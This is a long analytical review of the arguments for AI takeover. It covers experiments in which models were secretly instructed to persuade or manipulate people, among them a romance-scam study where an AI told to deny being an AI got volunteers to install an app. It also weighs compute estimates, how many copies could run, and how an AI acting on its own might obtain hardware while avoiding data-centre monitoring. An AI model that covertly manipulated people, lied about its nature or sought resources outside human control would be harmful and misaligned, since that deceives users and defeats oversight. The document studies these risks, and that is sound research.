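Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied choices about money and health as well as politics. They secretly instructed Gemini 3 Pro to steer people towards a particular policy, investment fund or food supplement. In some versions, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

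Results varied with the subject. People who had discussed investments with the model were more likely than those who had read the cards to stake a small bonus on their chosen funds. In the health experiment, talking to the model had no significant effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. In the political discussions, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of its messages containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more effective. These experiments show that AI can influence small real choices, but they don't show that it does so better than people, because none of them included human persuaders.

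Only one of the experiments on actions let a relationship develop over several days. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. One partner was a person with six hours of training in how scammers build trust, and the other was an AI instructed to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the AI's request and about four (18%) with the human's.

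The AI in this experiment wrote short messages and waited before replying to seem human, so it can't have won by flooding people with facts. Volunteers described it as a good listener and sent it most of their messages. The result needs repeating with many more people and more experienced human partners, but it suggests that an AI could have a second advantage, unlimited patience and attention, that short debates don't reveal.

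### Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They argued that success depends heavily on chance, so trained people already perform close to the best possible level. The donation experiment partly tests this prediction.

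That reason now looks wrong for small requests. AppcoUK's canvassers were trained and were raising money for a charity their firm knew well, yet an AI had more than three times their effect. That could not have happened if the canvassers had been close to the limit.

The forecast is harder to judge, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier experiment, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, so such a test does not necessarily show whether an AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The objection applies even more strongly to £1 that the participant has just received. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast was also particularly about teams of people with simple software, while the canvassers worked alone. And they admitted that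 they had not decided how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. If slow typing is another of these, AI's victory over the debaters is weaker evidence too.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, argues that events are already proving the forecast false. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. But that experiment measured opinions, not actions that require sacrifice. The essay also cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots. The harm in those cases is extreme, but they don't compare chatbots with human persuaders or show that an AI could cause such an outcome deliberately or reliably.

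The donation result makes the forecast less plausible but doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require an AI to outperform trained people at getting others to do something that would clearly leave them worse off.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss the subject on which the AI was meant to influence them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a chatbot service similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it.

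For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, it argued against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose this policy because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday topics such as jobs and money. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

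Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth of the size of the open one.

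One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of the people using the covert version, so the researchers added a daily economics story and suggested topics to give it more chances to do so. Even then, 40% never saw the chatbot mention basic income.

But rarity is only part of the explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who did hear the chatbot's case, the effect was less than a fifth as large as in the open conversation. People whose conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are much weaker than a sustained argument, and the sentences that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212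 in the open one.

Another experiment on the same service supports this explanation. The researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told to be positive about social media with half of them. This moved opinions about five times as much as the covert campaign on basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. So an AI can persuade people without revealing its purpose, provided they are already having a substantive conversation with it about the subject.

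Users of the version secretly instructed to persuade were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company or an AI that pushed harder would probably have more effect but would also be easier to catch, especially if outsiders regularly asked the chatbot the same questions and compared its answers.

Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on a subject people felt strongly about. But they acknowledge that the effect could be larger under other conditions. They told the chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it to persuade, though such training can make a model more effective. Participants had known the chatbot for only a month, and they knew they were in a study.

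The experiment is good evidence against one of Altman's worries, that a widely used chatbot could easily and quietly change what a whole population thinks. It is weaker evidence about influence through earned trust, because an official who relied on an AI for every briefing would give it chances throughout the day to influence them.

### Determined opponents and high stakes

These experiments show that AI reaches the second grade of persuasion, better than experts, in text conversations with willing strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who would never sign up for such a conversation might respond differently. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might be harder to beat than debaters and canvassers, and so might someone the listener already knows and trusts.

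The third grade remains unproven. Researchers in these experiments asked participants to give up at most a few pounds, a little time or their contact details, and many refused even that. Participants also had no reason to hold out. In Velez and colleagues' open conversation, many people changed their minds even though they could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so recognising an attempt at persuasion is not much protection. But persuading someone who has resolved beforehand to refuse, and who would lose a great deal by giving in, is very different.

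A more relevant experiment would give people a strong incentive to resist. Researchers could, for example, give each participant £300 and a secret code, then have some participants talk for several days to an AI and others to professional negotiators. Participants would be told that they will lose the money if they reveal the code to whichever one they are talking to, and some would be allowed to consult a friend. If most people gave the AI their code while few gave it to the negotiators, that would be strong evidence that AI was approaching the third grade.

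A failure would be harder to interpret. If *n* people take part and none gives in, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 300 participants, that is 1%. A limit of 1% would be reassuring if the AI had to win over one particular general, but not if it could approach a million people. Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 participants, who would have to be paid £9 million in total.

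Even this experiment would involve only money that people had just been given. Someone with authority over a power grid or an army has far more to lose, but also has training, colleagues and rules to fall back on. Companies already hire security testers to try to trick their staff into revealing passwords, and one could let an AI compete with those testers. That would test the AI on people with real responsibilities, though not on anyone whose mistake could be catastrophic.

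Researchers can't ethically go much further. Akbulut and colleagues used fictitious funds and supplements because, they write, it is not defensible to cause real harm in experiments on people. The romance-scam researchers used a harmless app because they could not ethically simulate the theft of someone's savings. Telling participants that the danger isn't real would avoid the harm but give them less reason to resist, as in the AI-box games. If researchers hid the purpose of the experiment, participants would behave more realistically but could not properly consent to the risk.

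The data could be dangerous too. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 of their conversations, partly because a developer could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive AI. Transcripts from an experiment that overcame determined resistance would be the most useful for such training.

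## Whether there is enough compute to build and run superhuman AI

Persuasion, hacking and research all take computing power when an AI does them. Takeover arguments make three claims about compute:

- More compute is enough to produce superhuman intelligence.
- Existing hardware is enough to run such a system in large numbers.
- An AI acting on its own could obtain the hardware it needs.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if superhuman AI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, more chips won't be enough to build it. But once someone has the idea, there may already be enough chips to run millions of copies of the AI.

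### Estimates based on the brain

The human brain is a physical object capable of human-level thinking, so it gives a rough guide to how much computation such thinking requires. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate this amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

The main estimate starts by counting the signals passed between neurons in the brain. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and an average synapse passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under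 10%.

Hardware of this power already existed in 2020. A $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither led to human-level AI. The estimate also assumes the right software, which Carlsmith says "may be very hard to create", enough memory, and fast enough connections between chips. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the strengths of all its synapses, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

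The estimate is therefore decent evidence that hardware doesn't rule out human-level AI. It doesn't say how to build it.

### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's estimate in a 2020 forecast known as "biological anchors". She also had to estimate the compute needed to train a system, which is usually far greater than the compute needed to run it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much, to train.

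Cotra compared training an AI with several biological processes. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one estimate of the computation needed to train a mind. Evolution also produced human intelligence, so another estimate is the computation in all our ancestors' nervous systems, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Between these extremes, she extrapolated from existing neural networks to estimate how much training a network of roughly the brain's size would need. She then projected hardware prices, algorithms and spending to estimate when somebody could afford each amount. Her median date for AI that would transform the world was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

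Developers have already passed the lowest anchor, the figure for a human lifetime. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times that figure. Either current methods learn much less efficiently than people do, or they lack something that more compute doesn't supply.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that such comparisons are little help in predicting when AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year computers first drew 20 watts. How much compute an AI needs depends on which algorithms people have discovered, and those algorithms may work nothing like a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used a comparison with the brain in 1988 to predict that a supercomputer would match human performance by 2010.

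Cotra's forecast allows for better algorithms and for great uncertainty, but its anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. Yudkowsky's objection is a strong argument against the date, but it gives little support to scepticism about takeover, because the true compute requirement could just as well be far below the anchors. Yudkowsky thinks human-level AI needs very little compute.

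### Whether scaling is enough

Most people who expect more compute to produce superhuman AI rely on trends in AI itself. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it accepts that algorithms and data also matter. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute (*C*) rises, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11%, and a thousand times by about 29%. A developer can use such a curve to forecast a larger model's error. But no formula converts that error into skill at running a company or defeating an army, so the curve doesn't show how much compute a takeover would require.

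The curve also depends on the method. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that an older type of network had a different curve in the same research. A new method could therefore make existing forecasts of the necessary compute irrelevant.

One objection to relying on scale is that data will run out or stop helping. Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which brings them quickly up to existing human knowledge but not clearly beyond it. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose solutions a computer can check, which partly answers the objection. This method suits mathematics and programming but is much harder to apply to politics or war, where results take months and nobody can rerun the event. More compute might therefore make AI superhuman at mathematics well before it does so at strategy.

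Another objection is that AI may be too unreliable to carry out long plans. If an AI gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. It finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step, but 90% of the time at 99.9%. Small error rates can therefore ruin long plans, but an improvement that looks small can make much longer plans feasible, especially if the AI also learns to notice and correct its mistakes.

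In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield general intelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Byrnes had cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a problem that had resisted everyone despite a $1 million prize. Researchers used AI to prove it in November 2026.

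But the same month, Epoch AI reported trying six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. According to its summary in *Our latest work*, none met the standard it would expect of an employee. A system that surpasses the best mathematicians at some problems can evidently still fall short of what is expected of an ordinary employee.

It is also hard to say how much of the progress came from scale. Epoch AI's index of general capability rose by 14 points a year after the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models use more compute because they work through a problem at length before answering, but developers also had to train them differently. The respondents may have been right that the old methods weren't enough, but may still have underestimated how soon better ones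 would work.

Premise 1 of the takeover argument requires only that somebody builds the system, and they can use new ideas as well as more chips. A proponent who claims that scale alone will be enough is defending a stronger claim than the argument needs. The only advantage of doing so is that trends in compute are easier to forecast than new ideas.

### How many copies could run

Karnofsky's argument from numbers takes for granted that someone has built a human-level AI and asks how many copies they could run. The calculation uses Cotra's framework. If *T* is the number of FLOP used in training, *r* is the number of FLOP per second that one copy needs, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, then the same amount of computation could run this many copies for a year:

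*N* = *T* / (*r* × 3.15 × 10⁷)

Suppose training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The compute used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million copies for a year. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* notes that this would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

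The figure is cautious in one respect, because it spreads the computation used in training over a year. Training might take only 100 days, in which case the same chips could afterwards run about 3.7 times as many copies at once.

No developer is known to have done a training run close to 10³⁰ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about a two-thousandth of that, and if training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take nearly five more years to reach 10³⁰. Developers of leading models rarely publish how much compute it takes to run them, but a common rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per token for every parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses. A model that used 200 billion parameters and produced 50 tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The table shows how the answer changes.

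| Training run | Compute to run one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (Karnofsky) | 320 million |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's plausible range) | 3.2 billion |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁷ (high end of the range) | 320,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10¹³ (the example model) | 790,000 |

With 2026 figures, the compute from one large training run would support hundreds of thousands of copies rather than hundreds of millions. Replacing Karnofsky's training run with Grok 4's divides the number of copies by 2,000. The compute needed to run each copy matters even more, since moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other changes the number by a factor of 10,000. Nobody can look up that figure, because the human-level system in the calculation doesn't exist yet.

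Counting FLOP only approximates how much AI work a chip can do, because a chip does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data from memory or another chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore includes memory and communication in its measure. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

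*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could be run, rather than the compute needed to train them. It multiplies the number of chips manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of the fast memory those chips need, by the number of agents each chip can run at once. It estimates that the chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

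Karnofsky's population is therefore realistic as a count of agents, and it could arrive well before 2036, the date assumed in the essay. But Li and Bye's total covers three years of the world's chip production, which many companies will divide and use for many purposes. Delays in building data centres could also hold the total back. A single developer with a tenth of the chips could run perhaps 3 million to 17 million agents on the best models.

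### Whether a copy is worth a worker

The calculation also assumes that each copy can do anything a person could do remotely. If the models Li and Bye count don't meet Epoch AI's standard for one employee, a hundred million of them aren't equivalent to a hundred million employees, however many hours they work.

Running many copies of a model could make up for some weakness in each copy. If each attempt at a problem has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and very hard for a political strategy. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel will make AI dramatically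 more capable.

Having many copies of an AI helps more when the work can be divided into tasks each copy can already do, such as writing to a million people or searching a million pages of code. The existence of "hundreds of millions of AIs" doesn't establish that they could do a task none of them can do alone. Anyone whose argument relies on copies should therefore specify which parts of the takeover can be divided in this way.

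### How fast the cost is falling

A system that is too expensive to copy today may later become affordable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 1/725 of the price.

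The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly for puzzles based on games, at 7- to 10-fold. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for being first, until competition brings the price down. This part of the decline makes AI cheaper for customers but doesn't let the same chips run more copies of a model.

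Other estimates vary widely with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price for a given level of performance at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier studies with results from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. Developers often make a cheap model by training it to imitate an expensive one, and such models do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. Below a certain size, a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article added that real work also includes the costs of retries, checks and human approval, which probably don't fall nearly as fast.

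Even so, the trend could quickly change the table's last row. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If a developer's budget for running AI grew that fast and the price of a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year, the number of copies it could run would grow 52-fold a year. It would rise from 790,000 to about 41 million after one year and more than 300 million after about a year and a half.

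However, those would be copies of a system that was no longer the best. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the leading models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year as they grow larger and reason for longer. The first superhuman system might therefore be expensive to run, and few copies would exist at first. By the time it became cheap, other developers would probably have equally good systems. Falling costs therefore support the argument from numbers much more than the idea that one AI would suddenly have an overwhelming number of copies before any rival did.

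### Whether an AI could obtain hardware by itself

An AI that stays on its developer's computers already has hardware, but people control that hardware. To act on its own, it would need other machines. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI notes that acquiring compute can be expensive and attract attention.

Li and Bye calculate that selling a fifth of the compute in their estimate at the prices developers now charge business customers would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Combined with their count of agents, this suggests that an agent running on a leading model nonstop costs roughly $80,000 to $800,000 a year, so a million of them would cost $80 billion to $800 billion a year. Owning the hardware is also expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

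Facilities of that size are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks their construction through satellite images and permits (*Epoch impact report 2025*). An AI might instead use machines that other people had built, and much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). But those machines have owners who expect to earn money from them. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In a shortage, few machines are idle, and owners have more reason to notice when expensive chips aren't doing what they should.

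These obstacles apply to a large population of AIs. Running a few copies takes much less compute, and a small model may need only a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. So if some future model were dangerous even as a single copy, restricting access to data centres might contain that level of ability for only about a year. The delay could be longer in practice because of the limitations of cheap models that Epoch AI describes.

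### If one graphics card were enough

Byrnes expects a much more efficient kind of AI to remove the hardware obstacle almost completely. In this view, language models are the wrong type of algorithm and will never become superintelligent, but the human cortex shows that a better type exists. The cortex uses more or less one learning method for everything from vision to engineering, and the instructions for growing the brain fit into a small genome. Byrnes guesses that once researchers discover something similar, a human-level AI that thinks at human speed will need about one gaming graphics card, both to run and to learn everything from scratch.

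*Foom & Doom 1* leaves the argument for the figure to Byrnes's earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. That essay takes the brain's computation as an upper bound and settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090 gaming card can do. A commenter objected that few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, and that graphics cards handle such sparse activity very differently from a brain. If so, a card rated for enough FLOP per second might still be far too slow.

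Training on a single card looks harder still. Thirty years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 10²³ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 would need about 36 years to perform. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, because researchers will make it efficient and spread it over many chips. Without any gain in efficiency, finishing in two weeks would take almost a thousand cards. That is still tiny compared with a modern data centre, so Byrnes could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still be right that monitoring large data centres would miss the project. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of people and groups around the world would be able to train such a system.

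The weaker part of the argument is the claim that someone will find this algorithm soon, or in such an efficient form. Byrnes gives a rough range of 5 to 25 years for AGI and expects at most 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. A commenter replied that modern language models also have a simple core, explainable in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research. The first version of a technology is also usually inefficient. If the first human-level system of the new type needed ten thousand times as much hardware as the best later version, it would have to run in a data centre.

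*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes a related claim, that AI could be vastly more efficient than the brain. It argues that the brain is already close to the physical limits, which would leave an AI little room to improve itself on the same hardware. This is a problem for Yudkowsky, who expects such improvement, but much less of one for Byrnes, whose argument only requires AI to match the brain. A commenter on the sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, expects better software to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before progress has to wait for new hardware.

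An algorithm that needed little compute to train would also undermine Karnofsky's calculation, which gets its enormous population of AI copies from the fact that training takes so much more compute than running. If training took 10²³ FLOP and a copy needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the compute used in training would run only about 32 copies for a year. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, but other parties would own nearly all of those chips. An AI that began unnoticed on a few graphics cards would still have to obtain more chips, unless a few copies were capable enough to take over without them.

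## Whether computation can replace experiments, factories and time

An AI that had just escaped human control would have no factories, laboratories or weapons of its own, however many copies of it were running. Many takeover arguments therefore assume that enough thinking quickly yields decisive technology. In these arguments, the AI improves its own software within months, then designs machines or weapons that nobody can match. Critics reply that thinking can't replace the experiments, equipment and time that research also needs.

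### How much extra thinking can achieve

Economists use production functions, formulas that relate the output of a process to its inputs, to study questions like this. The usual one in this debate is

*Y* = [*aC*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is the speed of progress and *L* is research labour, whether by people or AI. *C* is the other input, such as computing power for experiments or laboratory equipment, and *a* is the weight it carries, between 0 and 1. The number *r* sets how easily one input can stand in for the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*). If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of equipment. If it is below 1, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck, which limits output however much the other input grows. (At exactly 1, *r* is zero and the formula becomes *Y* = *C*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*).)

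Suppose *a* is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the other input stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, so *Y* = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2.

| Elasticity | Speed of progress with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
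| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

With a thousand times the labour, a year's progress would take six months at an elasticity of 0.5, about eleven days at 1 and less than a day and a half at 2. If the low figure is right, an AI could out-think every scientist alive and still need years to develop new technology, whereas at the high figure its opponents would have almost no time to respond. People who agree about how intelligent AI will become can therefore still disagree about this premise.

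Lowering the weight *a* from 0.5 to 0.2 also raises the speed limit, from about 6 to 56 at an elasticity of 0.71. Equal weights are a reasonable simplification for AI research, since OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to The Information.

### Compute as a bottleneck in AI research

The main input to AI research besides labour is computing power for experiments. This makes AI research the easiest field in which to measure the elasticity, and takeover arguments usually expect rapid progress to begin there. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new chips. But if researchers can only learn what works by running experiments, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

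Epoch AI raised this objection using an estimate from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research had a similar elasticity, no amount of thinking could make it more than about six times faster, though manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, so the size of the response gives the elasticity.

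Whitfill and Wu's baseline calculation, which counts the total computing power available for research, gives an elasticity of 2.58. But testing ideas on near-frontier models takes more compute as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the worked example, a thousand times the labour would speed up research about 330-fold under the baseline estimate, and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

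The data can't settle which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate "badly wrong", because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The baseline estimate is also fragile, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. They describe that last result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

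An elasticity above 1 wouldn't guarantee an explosion. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the growing workforce has to outpace the growing difficulty. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of this balance for three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, where anything above 1 means progress accelerates. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers could then eventually cause one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

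### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists have typically estimated the elasticity in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also describe what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one.

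Davidson also finds the implied speed limits hard to believe. At an elasticity of 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make AI software improve ten times faster than it does today. Yet they could design much better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the process more efficient. Companies also reorganise their work over time around whichever input is plentiful. That might take human managers decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems could do it in days or weeks.

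The history of the field is another argument against a low elasticity. The formula treats compute and labour alike, so a low elasticity also limits how much extra compute can achieve without extra labour. In the 13 years after 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew roughly a hundred-million-fold, while research labour grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the elasticity had been 0.7 throughout, nearly all of the additional compute per researcher would have been wasted, but few people in the field think it was.

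The dispute over near-frontier experiments, those close to the size of the leading models, is harder to resolve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson replies that the world's capacity to run these has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. Researchers may therefore be able to learn what they need from smaller experiments. But in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation with Davidson, James Tillman discusses breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Automated researchers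 limited to small experiments might test an idea like that and reject it.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so a lack of compute would matter little early in a software intelligence explosion but could stop it later. A thousandfold increase in labour gives a tenfold speedup if the elasticity is 0.83 and a 32-fold speedup if it is 1. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, achieved in under a year without new hardware, and gives it a 10–40% chance of happening despite the compute bottleneck.

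### New evidence from inside an AI company

Some evidence of what happens when AI does a large share of the research finally appeared in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

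That last finding bears directly on the elasticity, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. The acceleration also doesn't mean that AI can do the research by itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR judged AI not yet able to make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

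Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must have become. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If faster algorithmic improvement alone doubled the overall speed of progress, Cotra estimates that algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and experimental compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Because ideas also become harder to find, Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

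But this calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 without giving evidence for it. In the worked example, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.3 times the labour at an elasticity of 2, 4 times at 1 and 5.2 times at 0.71. Nobody can measure researchers' productivity accurately enough to tell these cases apart. The predictions differ greatly only for much larger increases in labour, which haven't happened yet.

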